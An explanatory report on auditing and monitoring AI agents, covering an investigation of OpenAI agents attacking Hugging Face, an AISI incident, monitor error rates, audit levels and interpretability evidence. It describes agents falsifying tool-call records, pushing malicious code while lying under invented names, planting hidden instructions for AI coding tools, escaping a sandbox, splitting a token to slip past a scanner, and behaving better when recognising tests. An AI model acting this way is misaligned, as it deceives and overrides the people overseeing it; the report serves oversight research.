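Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, did most of the transcript analysis and half-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation". He mainly concluded that nobody has good ways of understanding what large groups of agents are doing. The investigators still learned a great deal, and they say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. Their counts of messages and their traces from the board to the transcripts deserve more weight than their summaries of why agents acted as they did, because the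 counts and traces are easier to check.

Using a model from another developer would remove the most direct conflict of interest. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM 5.2, a model from Z.ai. An unrelated model can still make mistakes or judge too leniently, so investigators would also need to measure how much it misses.

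Investigators could estimate how many falsified entries an AI analyst misses by planting known cases. Suppose an investigator adds 50 transcripts with falsified entries to a large set, and the analyst finds 40 of them, or 80%. If it also finds 80 real cases, and people confirm them, a rough estimate of the true number is 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. The estimate will be too low if the real falsifications are harder to spot than the planted ones. Even so, a rough miss rate would help the investigator decide when to try another model or set of instructions.

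### Who set the terms

OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. It limited the inquiry to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the data came from July 7 or later. These limits excluded most of the earlier episodes, beginning in May, when agents used improvised message boards during training. They also excluded the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued until July 19. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, on topics such as the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning and their attempts at concealment. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

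METR had described the access that such an investigation needs before this one began. The Decoder lists its main requests, and the investigators received some of them:

| What METR asked for | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with most of the board activity from July 7 to 13 |
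| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |

OpenAI said it had cut off access to the research model, including for its own researchers. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from changing one feature of the situation to see whether the model still joined the attack.

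OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version had more than a hundred direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published one, so the investigators paraphrased others. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the report's conclusions. Readers can't check this because they can't see what OpenAI removed.

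OpenAI's own report has gaps as well. It omits the exact prompt that OpenAI gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The METR report describes the instructions in general terms, but outsiders can't check whether some detail of the wording encouraged the agents to cheat.

Critics can fairly say that the inquiry was not fully independent. OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the period, supplied the data, provided the AI analyst and reviewed the text. Platformer describes the access as voluntary, and OpenAI can decline to grant it next time. METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment beyond the free credits.

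The investigators nevertheless consider the access very valuable and call the exercise an excellent precedent. They had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and OpenAI staff answered their questions while the company's own inquiry was still under way. When they reported gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more data. The restrictions mostly limit what the investigators can report about causes and about events outside the week of July 7 to July 13. They affect the account of what the agents did during that week much less.

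The extra visits also changed the findings. OpenAI had planned for two days, but the investigators discovered the falsified tool calls only on their third visit, when they had the larger set of transcripts and time to follow up an earlier search. If they had stopped after two days, they would have published a report based on these transcripts without knowing that some entries were false.

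## Noticing an unexpected strategy while it is happening

METR's investigators found the false entries only after the attack on Hugging Face was over. A monitor is a person, rule or model that watches an agent's activity and raises an alert or stops the agent, so it may limit damage while the agent is still working.

A monitor can check each action before the agent takes it, follow a run in progress, or read the transcript soon after the run ends. Earlier checks can prevent more harm, but they slow the agent down. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal coding agents reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. For the shop, that would be soon enough to withdraw a bad repair before many customers paid the wrong price, but too late to recall a customer file from a public website.

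### What each kind of monitor has to know

| Kind of monitor | What it could do for the shop | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Block connections to any computer that is not on an approved list | A list of actions to allow or forbid |
| Detection of unusual activity | Raise an alert when a repair contacts a computer that few earlier repairs contacted | A record of ordinary repairs |
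| A model that reads the run | Judge whether the agent's commands fit the task | A description of the task and of what the owner would object to |
| Human review | Ask an employee to approve a change before it goes live | A person who knows the work well enough to spot a bad step |

Fixed rules can block an action outright, but like AgentSpy's rules, they cover only what somebody thought to write down. A detector of unusual activity works without a list of bad actions, but it has to learn from a period of good behaviour. If the shop's agent has edited test files since its first day, the detector will treat those edits as normal. The shop would also have to rebuild its record of normal behaviour after switching to a new model, because the new model may do ordinary repairs differently.

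A model that reads the run can work from a much broader instruction, such as "flag anything the shop's owner might object to". It may see only the agent's actions, or it may also see the agent's written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, found that a weak monitor detected more when it could read a stronger agent's reasoning, and that giving the monitor more computing time also helped. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning about them improved detection further. This reading takes a lot of computing. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) notes that METR's investigators, who were examining about a week of activity, began with a limit of 40 million tokens a minute and needed 400 million by their last visit.

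Overseers can also watch how people react to an agent. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find and diagnose unknown failures from users' responses. The shop could have a model read customers' messages for signs of a problem without specifying which problems to look for. This method doesn't need a list of failures, but it depends on somebody noticing the problem first, and customers rarely complain about a price that is too low.

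### The AISI incident

AISI had no dedicated monitor watching the hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 attacked real people's software. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the exercise compared a new cyber range, a simulated network for agents to break into, with an existing one. AISI did 122 runs with seven models across the two ranges. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

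Between July 25 and July 28, 2026, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions outside the scope of the test:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs. That figure is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

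Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of attack. Willison (2026), a blogger, reproduces the account of it from AISI's technical report. The agent searched GitHub for words related to its task and found a public project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code. To get the change accepted, it emailed both maintainers under invented names and posted a bug report with hidden instructions for AI coding tools. An outsider became suspicious and ran the code in an isolated environment, which the agent could then briefly access.

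When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to post a favourable review, planning to wait a few minutes to make the review look independent. It also edited its earlier activity to make it appear harmless. A human maintainer rejected the change, and AISI has found no evidence that the incident caused real-world harm.

AISI found out on the morning of July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

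The response was quick, but the hour is counted from the alert. The timeline Willison reproduces for the main attack covers 34.5 hours, and the first unsanctioned actions in the exercise date from July 25. The agent might have continued for longer if it had not used Tor.

### Why it happened

AISI says the agent did all this to complete its assigned task. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. Nobody had told it not to use the internet against real people, because AISI had not thought models with safety training needed that instruction. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough.

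Willison finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing filters. Those conditions made the attacks possible, but they probably don't fully explain them. The other five models did nothing similar in 44 runs, and in some runs an agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

AISI also cautions that it saw few events, under very specific conditions that don't match how the public uses these models. It can't say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its targets were real.

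Critics mostly objected to the lack of monitoring. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the incident with recent ones at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He says they had different causes but shared one failure: "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but agrees that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

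AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block actions during an evaluation. Staff must justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and they will check that each task can be solved by the intended route. AISI is also searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

The limits on internet access may be the most useful of these changes, because they can stop an attack that no monitor recognises. But agents may have good reasons to download tools from GitHub, so a rule for that site would have to allow downloads and block posts.

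### Unusual activity and harmful activity

The unusual step that triggered AISI's alert was not the harmful one. The harm came from the malicious code and the lies. A detector that looked only for unusual traffic could have missed both, because developers open accounts, propose code changes and email maintainers every day.

Suppose the shop has records of 1,000 repairs. In 300 of them, the agent opened the customer file to find an example of a wrongly priced order. In 200, it posted a bug report on the public page of a software package it uses. If these steps are unrelated, about 60 repairs (0.3 × 0.2 × 1,000) contain both. In the next repair, the agent does both and pastes customers' details into the bug report. A detector that flags rare steps or combinations will miss this, because neither the steps nor their combination is rare. If the agent fixes a long-standing rounding error with a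 tool it has never used before, the same detector will flag the repair, even though the shop would be delighted with it.

A model can make a useful discovery and break its restrictions in the same run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, which was meant to keep it off the outside network, and then posted the results on GitHub.

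OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six record-setting entries in a row cited it. Both the method and the escape were new, so an alert for novelty would give an overseer no reason to stop one and keep the other.

In OpenAI's second example, a model took steps that each looked acceptable but together were harmful. It was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt because it detected an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its code was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. The model wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner, so a monitor that read the whole run could have identified the purpose of the steps.

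OpenAI paused the model's internal use after incidents like these and built a monitor that follows the whole run. It can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. When OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before. OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. The rating seems too lenient for that case, since the outcome depended on luck.

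The shop could use unusual activity to decide which repairs to look at, and decide which ones to stop based on their effects. For example, it could let the agent try any new tool on a private copy of the pricing program, but pause it whenever customer data was about to leave the shop's computers.

### When most alerts are false

A monitor can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if harmful runs are rare. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of the harmful runs but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million runs:

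| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 95 | 9,999 |
| Also flagged by a second, independent monitor | about 90 | about 100 |

The first monitor raises 10,094 alerts, of which 95 are real, or about 1 in 106. In general, if p is the share of runs that are harmful, s the share of harmful runs that the monitor catches and f the share of harmless runs that it flags, the chance that an alert is real is:

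ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Even a monitor that caught every harmful run would raise this figure only to about 1 in 101. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 1 in 12.

A second check is another way to remove false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about 190 alerts remain, of which 90 (47%) are real. An employee can investigate 190 alerts far more thoroughly than 10,094.

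Independence is hard to achieve, though. Suppose half of the first monitor's false alarms come from something that always triggers the second one too, such as an unfamiliar but harmless tool. About 5,050 false alarms then get through both checks, and only 1 in 57 of the remaining alerts is real. Two copies of one language model with similar instructions could easily make the same mistakes. A model that reads the transcript and a fixed rule that checks network traffic would probably share fewer.

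The second check also discards about five real cases, so the two together catch 90% of harmful runs instead of 95%. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, criticises Anthropic for leaving out this loss. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag transcripts of simulated attacks, but not how many of those transcripts reach a person after the later filters. GovAI wants companies to publish that figure, along with the share of their models' output that they monitor at all. That share matters just as much, because a monitor that catches 95% of the harmful runs it checks, but checks only half of all runs, will catch fewer than half of the harmful ones.

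Tests of real monitors show the same problem. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Two in five alerts were therefore real, which is much better than 1 in 106, but the ratio depends on how common cheating is. If cheating were ten times rarer, the same monitor would catch about 200 real cases and still raise at least 3,000 false alarms.

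Much lower false alarm rates are possible. OpenAI's earlier monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Even if every alert had been false, the rate would have been below 0.01%. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system, and no real session triggered the highest level.

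These figures don't show how much the monitor missed. OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged every session that employees had independently flagged, but GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

### Why human approval weakens

The shop's agent makes 100 repairs a day. With the error rates above, the shop would get about one false alarm a day and a real one about every three and a half months. One alarm a day is manageable, but the employee who checks them may have dismissed a hundred in a row before the first real one.

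Asking for approval more often can make this worse. If each repair involves 12 requests for permission, the employee has 1,200 requests to answer a day. At 30 seconds each, that takes ten hours. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call the usual result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They review decades of research on automation and recent studies of AI, and identify several reasons why approval becomes less reliable as agents do more:

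- An agent produces plans, commands and reasoning faster than a person can read them.
- People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own view.
- People who are watching instead of working lose track of the situation, so they are badly prepared when they need to step in.
- People who hand over a task for long enough lose the skill they need to judge it.

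Even experienced developers can miss an unexpected strategy. One study in the review found that they treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A reviewer who makes these assumptions would easily miss an agent that edits the tests so that its code passes.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that careless approvals could teach an agent that bad actions are acceptable, because developers often train models on human feedback.

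Their paper is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from older automation or from chatbots, and some of the evidence on agents comes from developers' accounts of their own work. The evidence supports the claim that people get worse at reviewing routine actions when they have a long stream of them to approve. It doesn't show how quickly this happens with agents, or that human review in general is useless. The maintainer who refused the malicious code in July is a good counterexample to the idea that it is useless, although AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance made the difference between failure and success.

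That maintainer was judging a proposed change to their project, which is very different from answering the thousandth permission request of the day. The shop could make its reviews more like this by asking for approval only when a finished repair is about to go live, and showing the employee exactly what changed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend building in pauses at important points, rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and giving them regular practice at the work itself. All of these measures reduce the time agents save, so companies will be tempted to skip them.

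### What OpenAI now monitors

OpenAI has extended its monitoring since the July attack. In a September interview summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said that it now monitors all training runs, not just deployed models. It was also reviewing logs of agent activity going back to January 2026.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a system meant to let people step in before an incident escalates. It has four automated layers, followed by a human response:

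1. Probes read signals from the model's internal activity.
2. A model reviews what the agent has done.
3. An investigative agent examines the case.
4. A further automated investigation follows.
5. People decide how to respond.

Several layers can reduce false alarms, as the second check in the calculation does, but with the same risk of discarding real cases. The wider coverage is the clearest improvement, because even an excellent monitor can't catch anything in a run it doesn't watch.

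OpenAI says it tests the monitor on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has people try to defeat it, and audits current internal traffic. Tests on recorded incidents show whether the monitor would recognise strategies that somebody has already found. Audits of current traffic could reveal new ones if the auditors also read runs the monitor did not flag.

Such audits work best for common problems. In the million runs above, the first monitor misses five harmful runs and leaves about 990,000 unflagged. An auditor who reads 1,000 of the unflagged runs at random has about a 0.5% chance of coming across one of the five.

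## What an outside auditor can establish

OpenAI staff who read runs that the monitor did not flag are checking their employer's work, while an outside auditor has no such tie to the company. Suppose the supplier of the shop's agent claims that the agent never opens the customer database. A tester would put the agent in chosen situations and record what it does, and a monitor would watch real repairs and perhaps stop one. An auditor would start from the claim, ask for the evidence behind it, and decide whether that evidence is good enough.

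The auditor can run new tests or read the monitor's alerts, and can also check whether the supplier left failed tests out of its report and whether anybody acted on the alerts. The auditor can answer these last two questions from records and interviews, even if nobody understands how the model works. Claims about the model itself are much harder to audit.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in how much they can establish. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

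| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information the company provides | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less reliance on the company's statements | Something about risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
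| AAL-3 | The auditor takes few of the company's statements for granted | More about the full range of its systems, processes and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | The auditor takes the least for granted | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

Deeper access can include the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, the company can require auditors to read sensitive material on site, or have an AI system summarise material they aren't allowed to see.

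The difference between the levels would have mattered in the Hugging Face investigation. METR's investigators saw far more than most outsiders do, but OpenAI selected most of the data, so they could not have ruled out deception by the company. AAL-2 is a sensible target for the leading developers, but an audit at that level could not rule out deception either, and these companies' models could do the most damage.

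Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire when their assumptions fail, because a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Before July 8, 2026, an auditor might have found that OpenAI's test agents could not work together, because each ran separately and without internet access. That finding would have become false on the evening an agent left its first message in the package store. With annual audits, it would have gone uncorrected for months.

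They recommend that auditors examine slow-changing matters such as management in depth at regular intervals, review the company again after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor settings that change daily. But a finding can expire on time only if somebody notices that the assumption behind it has failed, and OpenAI did not know about the message board for almost two weeks.

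### Claims that something is absent

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that some claims are beyond any auditor who can only test a model from outside. Both work for Lexsi Labs, an AI company. Their argument has five steps:

1. Rules on AI increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, shows no early signs of escaping control, and cannot cause a catastrophe.
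2. The evidence that auditors can get comes mostly from behavioural tests, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour.
3. A model that hides a property during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had it.
4. A record that either model would leave cannot show which of the two the auditor has tested.
5. Behavioural tests therefore cannot verify that the property is absent, however well people run them.

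The third step carries most of the weight, and it is exactly true only of a model that hides perfectly. Suppose an auditor starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. Let q be the chance that a model with such an objective passes any one test, and suppose that a model without one always passes. If the tests are independent, the chance of a hidden objective after n clean tests is:

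0.1qⁿ / (0.1qⁿ + 0.9)

If the model always hides its objective, q is 1 and the chance that it has a hidden objective stays at 10% after any number of clean tests. If it reveals the objective in one test out of 100, q is 0.99, and 1,000 clean tests reduce that chance to about 1 in 200,000. The same clean record can therefore be worthless or very strong evidence, depending on q, which the auditor doesn't know.

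One case suggests that auditors should take seriously the worry that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. Anthropic's researchers then found a pattern in the model's internal activity that went with recognising a test. When they subtracted this pattern, the rate rose to roughly 8%, which showed that the 0% score was misleading. The 8% is not an estimate of how the model behaves in ordinary use, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's recognition of tests and may have changed the model in other ways.

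Seth and Sankarapu are right if "verify" means "prove". If an auditor only has to show that a hidden objective is unlikely, tests can help, as long as there is independent reason to think the model would fail to hide it. The first step of their argument is also questionable, because laws rarely require proof of absence explicitly.

### The audit gap

To compare what rules presume with what auditors can do, Seth and Sankarapu use five levels of access, from lowest to highest:

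- behavioural, in which the auditor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs
- outside-the-box, which adds documents about the model
- grey-box, which adds some internal information, such as the numbers the model calculates while it works
- white-box, which adds all the model's parameters, its training data and the training process
- state-embedded, in which a government uses its legal powers to look inside

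For a rule i, Aᵢ is the level of access needed to obtain the evidence the rule requires, and Vᵢ is the level that independent auditors can get. The audit gap is the interval [Vᵢ, Aᵢ]. A rule is Green if Vᵢ is at least as high as Aᵢ. It is Amber if Vᵢ is lower but special access arrangements could close the gap, and Red if auditors would need access that nobody yet provides at scale. Vᵢ is based on the access that AISI, METR and two similar organisations could routinely get under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. One-off arrangements, such as METR's visits to OpenAI, don't count.

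California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, shows how the rating works:

1. The law requires developers to publish a report on how they assessed catastrophic risks, and to report critical incidents within 15 days.
2. For the report to mean much, developers must be able to tell whether a model might, for example, escape their control.
3. The law accepts the developer's own report as evidence, with no outside audit before release.
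4. Checking the claims independently would take at least grey-box access, while auditors routinely get behavioural access. The gap runs from behavioural to grey-box, and the rating is Red.

The last step is inconsistent with how Seth and Sankarapu define A. They define it by the evidence that a law accepts, and their table lists that evidence for SB 53 as behavioural results and documents. On that definition, A is only outside-the-box, and the gap is much narrower. They reach Red by asking instead what access the underlying claims would need. That question is fair, but the rating doesn't mean that California demands proof that a model has no hidden objectives. They acknowledge that a developer can comply fully with SB 53 while the gap remains, and that regulators often ask for a careful process because proof is unattainable.

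Of the 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments assessed, three are rated Red, 16 are rated Amber, and one, Singapore's AI Verify, is rated between Green and Amber. The other, a United Nations resolution, has no rating. AI Verify has the best rating because its tests mostly address narrow claims, such as whether a system copes with specified inputs.

These totals are rough. One of the three Red ratings belongs to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. The United Arab Emirates' national strategy is rated Amber although the table gives no access level for it. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original text. Their finding that none is fully Green is more believable than the exact split between Amber and Red.

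### Evidence from inside the model

An auditor with grey-box access can read a model's activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Researchers fit the probe's weights to answers they have already labelled, for instance as honest or deceptive. The probe then flags any answer whose score passes a threshold.

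Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. The chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one was between 0.96 and 0.999. Even with results this good, most alarms would be false if deception were rare. The method also needs examples of the behavior it is meant to detect. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that it found an internal signal of reward hacking and built probes to detect it. Such a signal might appear even when the hack is new, which would make it far more useful than a list of known hacks for detecting unanticipated strategies.

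Another experiment is often cited as a reason to look inside models. In 2025, researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and asked several teams to find it. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25* reports that the team with only ordinary access to the model failed. Seth and Sankarapu credit the other teams' success to interpretability tools, but also note that the losing team had no access to the training data. A later comparison of methods found that searching this data was among the most effective. The experiment therefore supports giving auditors deeper access more clearly than it supports reading activations.

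*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method that doesn't require the auditor to choose a concept in advance. It starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out something important tends to score badly. Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output.

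An auditor looking for a strategy that nobody has described would find this very useful. But nothing in the training rewards a description for being true or clear to a person. The second copy might reconstruct an activation from words that would mislead a human reader. Auditors therefore have good reason to confirm anything important by another method, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did.

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* sets eight requirements for evidence of this kind. Experts in the field where people use the model have to define the safety property. Technical auditors then have to find the parts of the model responsible for it, confirm their role, and explain the result in the experts' terms. They also have to estimate how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, and check that any correction lasts and has no side effects. According to the paper, current methods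 cannot find the responsible parts automatically in large models, or give a faithful explanation with measured coverage. The second limitation is especially serious when an auditor claims that something is absent. If an auditor could explain 60% of how the shop's agent decides which files to open, a hidden objective could still influence the other 40%.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which a developer would support a claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

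- a probe that separates the relevant cases with a score of at least 0.95 on the 0-to-1 scale above
- an experiment that switches off parts of the model and shows that the behaviour changes
- a comparison showing that the relevant internal pattern appeared during safety training

An independent auditor would repeat the work on sealed computers, within a fixed computing budget, and publish the result even if the attempt failed. All three kinds of evidence could agree and still be wrong, but faking all three would be harder for a developer than faking one.

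The trial has two large limits. Seth and Sankarapu think the simpler evidence is practical for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of evidence is not practical for models above 405 billion. The trial also works only for claims that an auditor can settle with a set of examples. An auditor could test "the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons" this way, but no set of examples could settle "the model has no hidden objective". The trial would therefore leave the paper's main problem unsolved, although it could make other claims much more trustworthy.

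Anthropic, which has invested heavily in this research, has lowered its ambitions too. Its interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how models work, which has proved difficult. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that turn internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic uses, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

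Lindsey also explains why auditors increasingly need the tools. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Auditors who rely on written reasoning are therefore losing some of their best evidence, and its replacement isn't ready yet.

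The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used no internal evidence. Henry (2026) points out in the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the word "activation" does not appear in METR's 91-page report, and suggests that the model seemed unreadable because nobody had read it. That may be too hopeful, since the DeepMind team wrote in 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long reasoning. The agents in July combined all three.

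### Telling confusion from intent

After an incident, an auditor also has to work out why the model acted as it did. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues imagine a coding agent that puts a bug in the software that monitors it. The agent may have sabotaged the monitor or made a mistake. The developer has to respond either way, but clearer instructions would be a poor remedy for sabotage.

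Singh and colleagues recommend reading the model's reasoning for possible explanations, then testing each one by changing the situation and rerunning the model. In one of their experiments, the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. While reading the company's files, it found that the main client used the product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email.

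| What the researchers changed | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Replaced the surveillance material with harmless content | 0% |
| Removed the ethical content | 35% |
| Removed several possible reasons together | about 3% |

Ethical concern was the largest single cause, but not the only one. When the researchers changed who would receive the email, the rate ranged from 88% for the company's board to 11% for landlords. It was only 23% for a regulator, who could presumably do more about the surveillance than most recipients. The model seems to have acted as if the recipient's financial stake mattered.

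An auditor who tests explanations one at a time can wrongly rule out a real cause. In one case, changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it lowered the rate once the researchers had removed several other reasons. The model's own account wouldn't have settled the question either, because it contained many reasons at once, and the one that appeared most often was not the one with the largest effect.

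The method can also make a model look less guilty. In another experiment, DeepSeek R1 deceived its users, apparently to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written into its history. Singh and colleagues admit that it is often unclear what a change to the situation affects, and that complicated cases are much harder. They studied models that anyone can download, so they could repeat a run as often as they liked. An outside auditor needs the developer's permission to do that with a private model.

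Some cases fit neither description well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents with its models partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. A model that talks itself into believing that its targets are simulated is mistaken, but in a way that is convenient for its task. Anthropic said it planned an independent review with METR, which would be valuable because a developer has an interest in how people explain its model's conduct.

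### Managing without proof

Many useful claims don't require proof of absence. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to measure bias, check how a system copes with specified inputs, and show that a model has some ability. A single successful break-in proves that a model can hack. Tests can also expose bad intentions that a model does little to conceal. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its pre-release audits could catch an "overt saboteur", a model that it had trained to sabotage the company openly.

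An operator can also limit what an agent is able to do, so that the damage stays small even if the model has a hidden objective, and an auditor can check those limits. Seth and Sankarapu object that this shows only that the risk is low while the limits hold, whereas some laws concern the model itself. The objection seems weak to anyone outside the company, since the shop's customers care whether their details leak and much less about the agent's objective. A more serious problem is that limits can fail, as OpenAI's did in July, so an auditor has to try to break them as well as read about them.

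For what an auditor cannot establish, people can rely on liability and continued supervision, as Konrad and colleagues recommend in their comparison to surgeons. Aviation and medicine already work partly this way. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers know much more about how aircraft and medical devices fail than about how AI systems do, and that physics and chemistry limit what aircraft and medical devices can do.

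Both sides have a point, and which one should prevail depends on how much harm is possible. If the shop's agent overcharges customers, the shop can refund them and withdraw the agent. Liability works much less well for a catastrophe. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would need two years' revenue to pay for $1 billion of damage, and no payment could reverse any deaths. When a mistake could be that serious, the inability to check a claim about the model is a good reason to restrict how people use it.

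Seth and Sankarapu also ask lawmakers to state which claims tests can and cannot support. This would take very little effort, and it would stop companies from presenting a clean test record as proof of something it can't prove.

### What current rules require

Illinois will be the first US state to require outside audits of leading AI developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed the law on July 6, 2026, and that similar laws in California and New York have no such requirement. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audits begin on January 1, 2028.

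The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version from before final passage, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Every year, the developer must hire an auditor to check that it complies with these duties.

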